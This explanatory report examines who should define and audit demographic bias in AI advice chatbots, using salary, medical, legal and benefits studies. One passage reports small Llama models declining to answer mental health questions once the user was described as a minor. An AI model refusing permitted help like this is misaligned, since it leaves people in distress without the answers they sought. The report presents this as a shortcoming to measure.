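# Who should set and audit bias standards for AI advice systems

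## AI advice systems and the people responsible for them

An AI advice system is a product that uses a language model to answer a person's questions about what to do or what they are entitled to. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini act as advice systems when someone asks them about a symptom, a tenancy deposit or a pay offer. Narrower products, such as negotiation coaches and benefits checkers, are also advice systems. Bias is a concern in all of them because the advice may change with who is asking, even when the differences between people are irrelevant to the question.

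In a hypothetical case, two marketing managers in Denver, Claire and Daniel, each with ten years' experience, ask the same chatbot what starting salary to request for the same kind of job. It suggests $118,000 to Claire and $124,000 to Daniel. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran a similar comparison many thousands of times in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* and found higher salary targets for men than for equally qualified women. Claire and Daniel have no reason to suspect a problem, because both figures are plausible and neither person sees the other's.

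### The model and the product

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developer, the company that trains it, runs a very large amount of text through the program and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Further training on example conversations and people's ratings of answers teaches the program to respond to questions. When Claire asks about her salary, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word, selects one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Most products make this selection partly at random, so Claire could ask twice and get two figures. A difference of $6,000 between two single answers may therefore be due to chance. Only a difference that persists over many repetitions suggests that something in the question, or in the material sent with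 it, affected the answer.

Claire deals with a product, and the model is one part of it. The deployer, the company that builds the model into a product and offers that product to people, adds several layers:

- A system prompt is a block of instructions that the deployer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A deployer could use it to ask for ambitious salary figures, or to tell the model to disregard gender. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, quote one from the Chinese company DeepSeek that asks for "socially unbiased" responses.
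- Memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones.
- Retrieval fetches documents, such as a current salary survey, and places them in front of the model together with the question.
- Filters inspect the answer on its way out. The UK government's guidance on bias in language models, *AI Insights* (updated March 2026), describes filters that block a suspect answer and filters that send it to a human reviewer.

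The companies can also update any of these layers, or the model itself, without Claire noticing.

Each layer can create or remove a difference between Claire's answer and Daniel's. Born and colleagues name training data, later stages of training, system prompts and the sampling of answers as possible sources of the gap they found, but their study design does not let them separate these. They sent their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software reach a model directly. Their results describe particular model versions, and a consumer product running on one of those models might show a larger gap or none. Readers of an audit need to know whether the auditors tested the model or the product.

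Responsibility is also split between companies. OpenAI trains models and runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and deployer. The payments company Klarna runs its assistant on OpenAI's models, so both companies shape the assistant's answers. Raman and colleagues, who use "provider" for whoever makes a model available to others, argue that fairness emerges through deployment and use and is not a fixed property of the model. They say the deployer should evaluate the product in its setting because it is closer to users, while the provider should research how its training choices affect fairness and disclose whom it supplies. They warn that without this disclosure, each company can blame the other when a product discriminates.

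This division of labour may assign too little responsibility to developers. Born and colleagues found their gap in models that were not part of a consumer product, and Raman and colleagues accept that a bias in one widely used model can recur in every product that relies on it. A deployer can correct such a gap without having caused it, but a small deployer may lack the means to find it. The user can do the least. Claire controls only her question and what she chooses to disclose, and even that control is incomplete.

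### How a user's identity reaches the model

Users sometimes state personal details such as gender and age themselves. In their first experiment, Born and colleagues put gender and age into open-ended questions modelled on those professionals had asked a negotiation-coaching tool. People often have good reason to volunteer such details, since age and sex bear on many medical questions, and someone who wants help with a pregnancy discrimination complaint would need to mention the pregnancy.

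A name conveys the same information less conspicuously. In their second experiment, Born and colleagues signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. Names can also suggest race, age or social class, so the researchers used several for each gender to limit the influence of any single name. Companies can also infer gender from names. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) classified a sample of users by whether their first names were typically feminine or masculine, to compare what the two groups asked about pay.

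Writing style is harder to notice and much harder to remove. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations that 1,396 people had held with various chatbots, placed each one before a fixed question, and compared the answers. The salary questions were identically worded for every writer and gave the same job title, company, location, education and work experience, but the answers still varied with the writer's ethnicity, gender and age.

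The paper's title attributes this to the way people talk, which is somewhat more than the study's design can establish. As Kearney and colleagues acknowledge, some writers may have stated their identity outright. Many of the conversations also concerned the writer's values or a controversial subject, so the topic may have revealed as much about the writer's identity as the wording did. Kearney and colleagues also cite earlier work that separately supports the idea that models register style. In that work, probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, recovered an author's age and gender from social media posts and online reviews.

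AI products with stored memory can use details about a user's identity from a conversation the user has forgotten. If Claire asks about maternity leave in March and salary in June, the product may attach a note about the leave to her salary question, even though she didn't mention it that day. Raman and colleagues want deployers to disclose how much of a user's history they keep and how they use it, partly because outsiders otherwise cannot distinguish personalisation from stereotyping. Their examples include Snapchat, which uses chat history to personalise recommendations.

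An instruction to leave names out of questions would therefore achieve little, because Claire's earlier conversations and writing style would still reach the model.

### Advice to a person and decisions about a person

An employer's decision about a salary is much easier to supervise than a chatbot's advice about one, even though both may lead to the same salary. An employer who offers Claire $118,000 has made a decision about her, while a chatbot that suggests she ask for $118,000 has given her advice she is free to ignore.

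An employer has a defined pool of people who applied for the same job and records of what it offered them, so an investigator can sort the offers by sex and calculate the difference. A chatbot has no such pool because its users ask about different jobs in different words, and the deployer often does not know their sex or ethnicity. Raman and colleagues would like deployers to gather that information and share it at least with auditors and agencies, though they concede that disclosure is not always safe for some people, such as non-citizens.

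Outcomes usually go unrecorded too. Claire negotiates a week later, by telephone, and the result never reaches the chatbot. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges this limit in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), where its researchers could not tell from transcripts how people acted on the guidance or whom they would otherwise have asked. The missing record matters most when bad advice stops a person from acting. When a benefits office refuses a claim, the refusal is on record and the claimant can challenge it, but someone whom a chatbot wrongly tells that they do not qualify may never apply, and the office will not know about them.

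Users also have nothing to compare their advice with. Born and colleagues point out that an employer typically holds the data needed to compare the terms it offers men and women, but a candidate cannot see the advice that an otherwise identical counterpart received. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a user would have to know about the counterpart's answer before complaining about her own. Deployers are better placed to make the comparison because they hold the conversations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have run automated classifiers over large samples to find out what people ask. But real users differ in many ways at once, so to isolate the effect of identity, even a deployer has to send the same question many times, changing only the signs of who is asking.

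### How many people ask chatbots for advice

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A fifth of adults used them for medical advice, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work.

Health advice is the best-documented kind of AI advice. A further survey in June 2026, reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked about eight specific purposes and found that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of them. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The total is higher than in the survey four months earlier, probably because of the detailed questions more than any growth in use. But use is growing, according to KFF (2026), a health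 policy research organisation, which found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Worldwide, more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Some of them ask about entitlements. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions on eligibility and enrolment.

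Pay is also a large category. OpenAI counted nearly 3 million ChatGPT messages a day about wages and earnings in the United States in January and February 2026. Unlike Claire's question, about 26% of these are only requests to convert pay from one form to another, such as an hourly rate into a yearly salary. Roughly 30% concern the pay for a specific role, in general or at a particular company.

The figures for law and money cover only people who already had a problem or were already looking for help. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, surveyed 3,287 people with the Administrative Fairness Lab between December 2025 and January 2026 for its report *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports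 a Gallup finding that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the share of all adults is about 13%.

Anthropic's study covers all these subjects, but for only one product. Its researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from unique users, and classified roughly 6% of them as requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of those requests, careers 26% and personal finance 11%. The researchers counted only people who asked what they themselves should do, which would exclude requests for general facts such as "What do marketing managers earn in Denver?"

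The best argument for supervising advice more lightly than decisions is that people often use AI advice without relying on it alone. In the JUSTICE survey, only 6% of chatbot users depended on the chatbot alone, and chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help. A second source can expose a bad answer, but it is less likely to expose a biased one, since Claire's $118,000 would look reasonable beside most published pay ranges. Some people also have no other source of help. Anthropic's researchers found users who told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

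### Defining, measuring, checking and enforcing

Proposals to "audit AI for bias" often run together four jobs that need different skills and different kinds of authority.

Somebody has to define unacceptable bias. In the salary case, that means deciding whether a gap of $6,000 (about 5%) is too large, which groups the rule protects, and whether any reason could excuse the gap. These questions are about what people owe one another, so technical skill does not settle them.

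Born and colleagues, like Kearney and colleagues, measured bias by asking questions, collecting the answers and calculating the gap. Measuring a gap doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable. Researchers commonly report whether a gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but with enough repetitions a gap of a few dollars will pass that test. Raman and colleagues deliberately decline to prescribe fair outcomes for general-purpose AI and ask companies to evaluate and disclose instead. They argue that the right outcome depends on a context nobody knows in advance. Their approach produces useful information, but it gives Claire no basis for saying that her chatbot failed.

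Checking the people who measure bias means finding out whether their test would have detected a gap if one existed, whether another team gets the same result, and whether they had a stake in the result. If a company reports no difference between men and women, its product may be fair or its test may be too weak to find a difference, and the headline result alone doesn't show which.

Enforcement requires the power to order a deployer or developer to correct its product, take the product off the market or make the company pay. That power may depend on how a company presents its product. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, describes general-purpose chatbots as unregulated but expects that tools set up specifically to give financial advice would fall within its remit. Two products could therefore give the same answer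 about a pension, but a financial regulator would oversee only one of them.

Under the *AI Insights* guidance, one organisation does most of these jobs. It sets its own bias thresholds in line with its governance requirements and risk tolerance, maps them to regulatory requirements, and records who approved them. It then runs the tests, and an automated gate blocks any release that exceeds the thresholds. Monthly external audits start at the "critical" risk level. A public salary chatbot would probably reach that level, because public-facing content starts at "high" and open-ended answers raise the rating by one step. The external auditor would then check the chatbot against thresholds chosen by its deployer.

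## What makes advice biased, and what tests have found

Researchers test an advice system for bias by looking for systematic differences between the answers that different people get. They can keep the question the same and change who asks it, compare the average answers that groups of users receive, or compare how often each group gets wrong answers. These measures can give different results for the same system, so a finding of "no bias" means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers used. A difference on any of them may still be justified.

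### Three measures

The counterfactual difference is the change in the answer when only the signs of who is asking change. If Y(q, A) is the average answer over repeated runs of question q when the asker appears to belong to group A, then:

D(q) = Y(q, A) − Y(q, B)

Suppose a tester sends the salary question three times under Claire's name and gets $117,000, $118,000 and $119,000. The tester then sends the same words three times under Daniel's name and gets $123,000, $124,000 and $125,000. The averages are $118,000 and $124,000, so D(q) for this question is −$6,000. The result for a whole test is the average of D(q) over all its questions.

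The group gap in average answers compares what two groups of users receive, whatever they asked:

G = average answer to users in group A − average answer to users in group B

Suppose a chatbot tells every nurse to ask for $80,000 and every engineer to ask for $120,000. Three female nurses and one female engineer get an average of $90,000, while one male nurse and three male engineers get an average of $110,000. G is −$20,000, but D is zero, because the chatbot gives the same figure to both sexes in each job and the whole gap comes from the jobs people asked about. Conversely, if a chatbot takes $6,000 off every woman's figure, but the women ask about jobs that pay $6,000 more, G is zero and D is −$6,000.

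The group gap in error compares how often the system is wrong:

E = share of wrong answers in group A − share of wrong answers in group B

Suppose 100 disabled users and 100 other users ask a benefits checker whether they qualify for a benefit, and half of each group do. The checker's answer is yes for 50 people in each group, so the group gap in average answers is zero. But it applies out-of-date rules to a disability benefit that most of the disabled users asked about. It gives 20 disabled users a wrong no and another 20 a wrong yes, an error rate of 40%. Among the other users it makes five mistakes of each kind, an error rate of 10%, so E is 30 percentage points. The counterfactual difference, like the group gap, is zero, because anyone who gave the same facts about the same benefit would get the same answer.

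The measures also require different information. A counterfactual test requires only access to the system. To measure a group gap, the tester has to know who the users are, and to measure an error rate, the tester needs an agreed right answer. Salary questions rarely have one, so a tester can show that Daniel got a higher figure but not that $118,000 is wrong.

### The same questions from different writers

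Kearney and colleagues came closer to ordinary use than most researchers, because they took their signs of identity from 8,011 real conversations by people who had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other traits. They combined these conversations with 534 test questions: 102 on medical symptoms, 100 on legal rights, 100 on eligibility for US government benefits, 132 on politically charged facts and 100 on starting salaries. This produced more than four million prompts for each of two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

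A typical medical question gave a symptom and its duration and asked whether to see a doctor. The models had to answer yes or no or, for salary questions, give a single dollar figure. For the yes/no questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes", so they could detect a shift too small to change the answer.

Two people's conversations differ in much more than the writers' identities, so this was not a strict counterfactual test. Kearney and colleagues used mixed-effects regression, which here estimates how much the answer changes with one trait after adjusting for other factors, such as age and the type of conversation. The method can also account for one person having written several conversations. The result is an adjusted gap between groups' average answers. Unlike the gap between nurses and engineers, this one cannot come from differences in the questions,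 because every group faced the same ones.

The researchers report two results for each group. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a group's answers differ significantly from those of a reference group, such as White users or men. Bias is a consistent direction in those differences across all the questions in a field. If a model were more likely to send women to a doctor for a headache but less likely to send them for a sore throat, it would be sensitive to sex on both questions, but the two shifts could cancel out and leave no bias.

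In some fields, more than half of the questions got different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. For non-binary users compared with men, the share was around 10% to 20%. The researchers tested each question at the 5% level and describe no correction for the number of tests, so chance alone would produce a difference on about 5% of questions. The shares above half are far too high for chance to explain, but the lowest shares for non-binary users are much closer to that 5%.

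The consistent differences ran in several directions:

| Field | Direction of the difference |
|---|---|
| Salary | Both models suggested less to non-White users than to White users. Llama 3 suggested more to women than to men, and Qwen3 suggested more to non-binary users than to men. Older users got lower figures. |
| Medicine | Both models tended to send non-White users to a doctor more readily than White users, except users of mixed ethnicity, whom they sent less readily. Qwen3 sent non-binary users less readily than men. Older users were less likely to get this advice. |
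| Law | Qwen3 gave Black users more answers in their favour than White users, and users of mixed ethnicity fewer. Llama 3 gave women and non-binary users more than men. |
| Benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified than to tell men. |
| Politics | Both models gave more liberal answers to women, non-binary users and Hispanic users, and more conservative answers to Black users. Older users also got more conservative answers. |

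A doctor had checked that the right answer to each medical question did not depend on the patient's demographic traits. Even so, it is unclear who benefits from the differences in the medical answers, since an unnecessary visit to a doctor has downsides too.

The differences were also small. The largest salary gap was just over $400, about a third of 1% of Claire's $118,000. On the paper's charts, most shifts in yes/no answers by gender and ethnicity are no more than about 0.1 in log odds, which would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 52.5%. Sensitivity could be high even with such small effects because the researchers compared thousands of conversations on each question.

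The two models tended to favour the same groups in medicine and politics, where the correlations between their results were 0.68 and 0.81. In law the correlation was −0.52, so a group that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other. A test of one model is therefore weak evidence about another, at least for legal advice.

Several features of the design limit how far the results apply to ordinary chatbots. Kearney and colleagues tested two open models, which anyone can download and run, and allowed them only one-word or one-number answers, without the explanations and caveats that normally come with advice. For medicine and law, they also picked the version of each question on which each model was least certain. A model close to evenly split between yes and no is easier to shift, so the results in those fields probably overstate how sensitive the models are on clear-cut questions.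 The great majority of the Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans, although the questions concern American law, benefits and pay.

### How the task affects the result

Some tasks leave little room for bias to appear. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave an exam and a request for salary advice to four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

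The exam had 1,800 multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The researchers told each model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a migrant, and the scores barely changed. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five were statistically significant, and only two remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

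In the salary test, the user's message stated a sex, an ethnicity or a migration status and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior specialist post in Denver, in one of five fields. Each model answered every version 30 times. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were significant at the usual 5% level, where chance would account for about 20. In many of these cases, women got substantially lower figures than men. Figures were also lower for people of colour and Hispanic users in some tests. Refugees mostly got lower figures, while expatriates tended to get higher ones. The result for women agrees with that of Born and colleagues but is the opposite of what Kearney and colleagues found with Llama 3.

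Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the traits with the highest average figures into one person, a male Asian expatriate, and those with the lowest into another, a female Hispanic refugee. The man's figures were significantly higher in 35 of 40 tests. The comparison shows that gaps can add up, but it is a poor guide to what a typical user would experience because the researchers chose these extremes from their own earlier results.

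Stable exam scores are weak evidence that a product gives its users equal advice. In the exam, the model was given a persona, whereas in the salary test the persona was the user's. An exam question also has a right answer that the model may have learned, while a salary request has a wide range of plausible answers.

Pain treatment leaves doctors plenty of room for judgement, and their record on it is poor. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite evidence that American doctors undertreat pain in minority patients. They also cite an emergency-department study in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. A model trained on medical text might have learned the same biases.

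Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some models in several settings, giving 24 configurations and 58,080 responses. Each model played a physician who read a case, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose whether to give an opioid or other painkiller. The researchers presented each case with eight patients, covering four racial or ethnic groups and both sexes, and compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. They stated the patient's race and sex in half of the design and used a name instead in the other half. They wrote six cases with the help of a language model and took 50 more from Q-Pain, a set written by a clinician.

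None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction within individual configurations, and all six favoured Black patients. Changing the patient's identity altered a model's answer a median of half a percentage point more often than repeating the identical question did.

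The evidence on opioids is weaker. On the six cases in their first study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The larger set of 50 cases narrowed this uncertainty, and most of its differences were equivalent to zero within 10 points. But nine of the 17 configurations tested on that set offered an opioid to the White man at least 95% of the time, and a model that nearly always offers the drug has little room to treat patients differently. The clinician's reference answer was also a low dose of the opioid in all 50 cases, so the test could not show whether a model correctly refuses the drug for some patients and wrongly refuses it for others.

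The choice of model made a far larger difference than the patient's identity. The share of responses that gave the White man a high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Even the same model, Gemma 3 12B, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A patient could therefore get better or worse advice depending on the product, even if each product showed no bias between patients.

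The null result also concerns a doctor's judgement of a patient. A patient who describes her own pain to a chatbot gives it more clues about who she is, and she wants to know whether to seek help at all. Kearney and colleagues tested something closer to that question and did find small differences.

### Wrong answers and refusals

A difference in average answers does not show who gets the worse advice. In the benefits test by Kearney and colleagues, women were told less often than men that they qualified. Half of those questions described people who did not qualify, so women may have missed out on more benefits or avoided more applications that would have failed. The researchers measured consistency but not accuracy, although their benefits questions had agreed answers.

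In another experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues, the user stated a sex, gave an answer to an exam question and asked the model whether the answer was correct. Wherever the model treated men and women significantly differently, it was more likely to accept the woman's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This helps women who answer correctly but misleads those who don't.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) measured error more directly in *HALF*, testing eight models on 12 datasets in fields from medicine to translation. In one medical dataset, they added the patient's gender or ethnicity to each question. DeepSeek V3 answered 64.5% of the original questions correctly. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for male patients and fell by 1.4 points for female patients, a gap of three points. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap was about 0.6 points. The published figures have no margins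 of error, so chance may explain part of these gaps. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, a separate medical benchmark on which 12 models showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups.

The largest drops that Mekky and colleagues recorded came mainly from refusals. On a mental health dataset, adding that the person was a minor cut the scores of two small Llama models by about 35 points out of 100, mostly because the models declined to respond. A tester who discarded refusals would miss this, even though a person in distress who gets no answer is served worse than one who gets a useful reply.

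A system can also have equal error rates across groups and still give poor advice. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the three small Llama models earned the best fairness scores of the eight models tested, because their results varied little between groups. But they scored only about 12 to 26 out of 100 on the task, so every group got bad answers. The gap in error rates between groups is useful to someone choosing a product only if the error rate is reported with it.

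### Weighting differences by harm

A biased film recommendation matters less than a biased answer about chest pain, but most bias tests count them equally. HALF, which stands for Harm-Aware LLM Fairness, gives each dataset a weight according to the harm that bias could do:

HALF = 100 × (sum of w × s) ÷ (sum of w)

Here s is the model's fairness score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight. Mekky and colleagues give a weight of 3 to medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, 2 to education, recommendations and translation, and 1 to news summaries and general-purpose chatbots. A model that scored 0.5 on one medical dataset and 0.9 on one set of news summaries would get 100 × (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9) ÷ 4, or 60, compared with 70 under an unweighted average.

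Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest HALF score, 60.7, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 58.5. The largest of the three Llama models had the lowest, 41.6. No model did well in every area. Llama 3B, for example, scored 0.87 on education and 0.16 on recommendations.

Mekky and colleagues' published scores do not support their claim that the weights change the ranking of models substantially. For all eight models, the scores they label "unweighted" match the results on a single chatbot dataset called BBQ. A plain average of the 12 published scores ranks the models in nearly the same order as the weighted average, with only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped. The case for weighting by harm does not depend on this comparison, but the study gives little evidence that the weights matter much in practice.

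The low weight for general-purpose chatbots is also hard to defend when people use them for advice. Mekky and colleagues reason that users generally understand a chatbot's limits, do not treat its answers as authoritative and can look elsewhere. They would move a specialised medical or legal chatbot to a more serious category. But many people already ask general-purpose chatbots about their health, and a question about chest pain is as serious there as it is in a specialised medical chatbot.

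A total score can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-4.1 scored 47.5 overall but only 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. One of the two medical datasets measures whether misleading hints cause the model to make mistakes, which is unrelated to a patient's identity. Someone choosing a system for health advice would learn more from the separate results than from the total.

### What developers measure themselves

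Developers can test their products on a scale that outsiders cannot match. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes a counterfactual test that compared ChatGPT's responses to identical requests from users with different names. OpenAI called the subject "first-person fairness", meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to look for patterns across millions of real requests. The study covered 66 tasks, two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and six models. It found no difference in overall response quality, including accuracy, between users with different kinds of names. GPT-4o flagged harmful stereotypes resulting from names in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks with long answers, such as writing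 a story.

These results are reassuring about blatant stereotyping, but they are weaker evidence about advice on pay or benefits. A rater comparing $118,000 with $124,000 would see no stereotype in either figure. GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones, so the figures for race are less certain. The researchers also changed only names, although they acknowledged that other information probably affects the answers too.

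OpenAI said in 2024 that it had added this method to its standard evaluations. It still listed a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation" in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the document that reports the model's safety tests. The later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the launch, and none of them concerns differences between demographic groups of users. OpenAI also warns in that card that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. To tell whether bias had grown or shrunk, an outsider would need a test that stays the same from one model to the next.

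OpenAI also treats some users differently by design. When it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, it applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods. A counterfactual test on age should detect this difference, but an auditor could not tell from its size whether it was a safeguard or a defect.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test for political bias that uses realistic prompts and measures several forms of bias, starting with conversations in US English. The test excludes behaviour tied to web search, so it covers the model's own answers better than answers based on search results.

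### From different advice to harm

The tests consistently show that signs of identity can change a model's answers, and that the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the task. No group comes off worst in all of them. They also show that a good result in one field doesn't reliably predict the result in another. That conclusion rests mostly on one-word, one-number or multiple-choice answers, which are the easiest to compare.

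None of the studies tracked what happened to users after they received advice. Kearney and colleagues used real people's conversations, but those people never asked the test questions. The job applicants in Sorokovikova and colleagues' study and the patients in the pain study were fictional. OpenAI examined responses to real requests, but not their effects on users. The weights in HALF are judgements about how much harm bias could do, not measurements of harm.

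A $400 gap in a suggested salary might disappear when people round their request to the nearest $5,000, or it might carry over into the job offer and affect every later percentage raise. Finding out would take a trial that gave job applicants different advice at random, recorded what they asked for, and compared the salaries they accepted.

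## Which differences in advice are acceptable

A difference in advice is acceptable when there is a good reason for it, and its size alone doesn't show whether there is one. If Claire had asked about a job in a cheaper city than Denver, a figure $6,000 below Daniel's could be good advice. But a lower figure given only because she is a woman is bad advice, even if the gap is just $400.

### The argument for identical advice

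The argument for giving Claire and Daniel the same figure has three premises:

1. The facts relevant to their questions are the same.
2. Their identities are not among those facts.
3. People with the same relevant facts should get the same answer.

The last premise is a form of Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. Few people reject it, but it needs a definition of "the same answer", because a chatbot rarely produces identical text twice. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a study from Meta, look at an answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. If x and x′ are two prompts that differ only in a demographic trait, then for every combination h of these features:

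p(h | x) ≈ p(h | x′)

Each kind of answer should be about as likely for Claire as for Daniel. Names and pronouns can differ, but the salary figure and the amount of detail should not. The answer also should not be based on an assumption that Claire needs more encouragement to negotiate.

The relevant facts are certain to be the same only in a test, where the tester copies the question, because ordinary questions leave things out. If Claire doesn't mention that she manages a team of thirty, a model may answer as if she fits what is typical of people like her. A group average is a poor substitute for the fact itself, which Claire could supply if the chatbot asked.

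Whether identity is relevant depends on the question. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). They labelled 1,737 pairs (67%) as needing the same answer and 379 (15%) as needing different ones. For the other 466 (18%), which included a request for advice before a blind date, they accepted either the same answer or different ones. Among the 1,144 pairs from a set of health questions, they labelled 77% as needing the same answer and 8% as needing different ones.

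A pair needed different answers if, for example, the trait changed a health risk or the request concerned a resource that differs between groups. The label also had to specify the content that should differ. The researchers developed these rules with domain experts, and OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol applied them. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on contestable value judgements, and the percentages would change with a different set of questions. Still, they support treating identical advice as the default and allowing exceptions for stated reasons.

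### Stated and inferred traits

Even a relevant trait can improve an answer only if the system identifies it correctly. Suppose 100 of a legal chatbot's 1,000 users are non-citizens, and the chatbot guesses immigration status from writing style. It flags 80 of them as non-citizens, but also flags 90 of the 900 citizens. More than half of the 170 people it flags are therefore citizens, who get advice meant for non-citizens. The 20 non-citizens it misses get advice meant for citizens.

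*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls this kind of guessing "implicit personalization" and objects that it reduces people to "feature vectors" and can worsen existing biases. Users also cannot correct a guess they don't know about. A user who gives the wrong age can see the mistake in her own message, but she can't see that the system has wrongly assumed she is a non-citizen.

Some inferences about users are harmless. If a user writes that she is 34 weeks pregnant, the system can reasonably assume that she can become pregnant, because the assumption follows from a fact in her question. A guess based on spelling or a surname relies instead on what is typical of a group.

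A user's mention of a trait doesn't automatically justify different advice. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that very explicit signs of identity, such as a direct statement of the user's gender, produced stronger bias than subtler ones. If a user tells a chatbot her age while planning a holiday, and the product's memory carries it into a later question about pay, her age is still not a relevant reason to suggest a lower salary.

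The main argument for using traits more freely is that it can make answers more helpful, and *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* cites research in which tailoring answers by gender or race had this effect. But a measure of helpfulness can itself be biased. Demir and colleagues tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human ratings. In 73.8% of comparisons, it scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a man rather than a woman, and in 69.0% it did so when the prompt described a White rather than a Black person. Ordinary training with this reward model improved a small language model's answers overall but increased the differences between groups.

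### Hard cases

Sex can change what a symptom means. Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a sharp pain low on one side of her abdomen since the morning. An ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb and can be fatal, is a possible cause for her but not for most men. She stated her sex, it affects the risk, and she would almost certainly want the chatbot to consider it. However, sex is only a proxy for whether someone could be pregnant, since some women cannot become pregnant and some transgender men can. It is therefore safest for the chatbot to ask about pregnancy, which also protects users who could be pregnant but never mentioned their sex.

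Drug doses can differ for a similar reason. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration had manufacturers halve the recommended dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, because women clear it from the body more slowly. A woman who states her sex and asks about the dose should therefore get a different answer than a man would.

Race once had a similar role in estimates of kidney function, which doctors use to set doses of many drugs and to decide who can join a transplant list. A widely used equation from 2009 combined a blood test with age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. American patients generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their result is 20 or below, so raising a Black patient's result from 18 to 20.9 could delay their transplant. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology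 recommended a new equation that omits race but keeps age and sex.

A chatbot that still used the old multiplier would be relying on a trait the user may well have stated, but the medical profession no longer supports the reason for using it. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which all four commercial models tested gave some answers based on debunked ideas about race and medicine. But banning every use of race in medicine would go too far. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which medical models that ignored race could be worse at correcting racial disparities than models that used it. Each adjustment needs its own evidence, which a patient can reasonably ask to see.

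Differences in advice are easiest to justify when a rule sets an age limit. Medicare, the US health insurance programme, generally covers people from 65, and one of Kearney and colleagues' test questions came from a citizen "under 65 years old" who asked whether anything might disqualify them. A 40-year-old and a 66-year-old should get different answers because the rule refers to age. An age inferred from writing style would be useless here, since style can't distinguish a 64-year-old from a 65-year-old. A good answer would also explain that some younger people qualify through disability.

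Salary advice that favours women is much harder to judge. Suppose employers in Claire's field pay men what they ask for but negotiate women down by 5%. Claire would then have to ask for about $130,500 to get $124,000, so identical advice would leave her with less than Daniel. This is the best argument for giving her a higher figure. But the pay gap in national statistics partly reflects different jobs and hours, so it is weak evidence about how one employer treats two candidates for the same job. A higher request could also cost Claire the offer, and Daniel would get a lower figure than Claire because he is a man.

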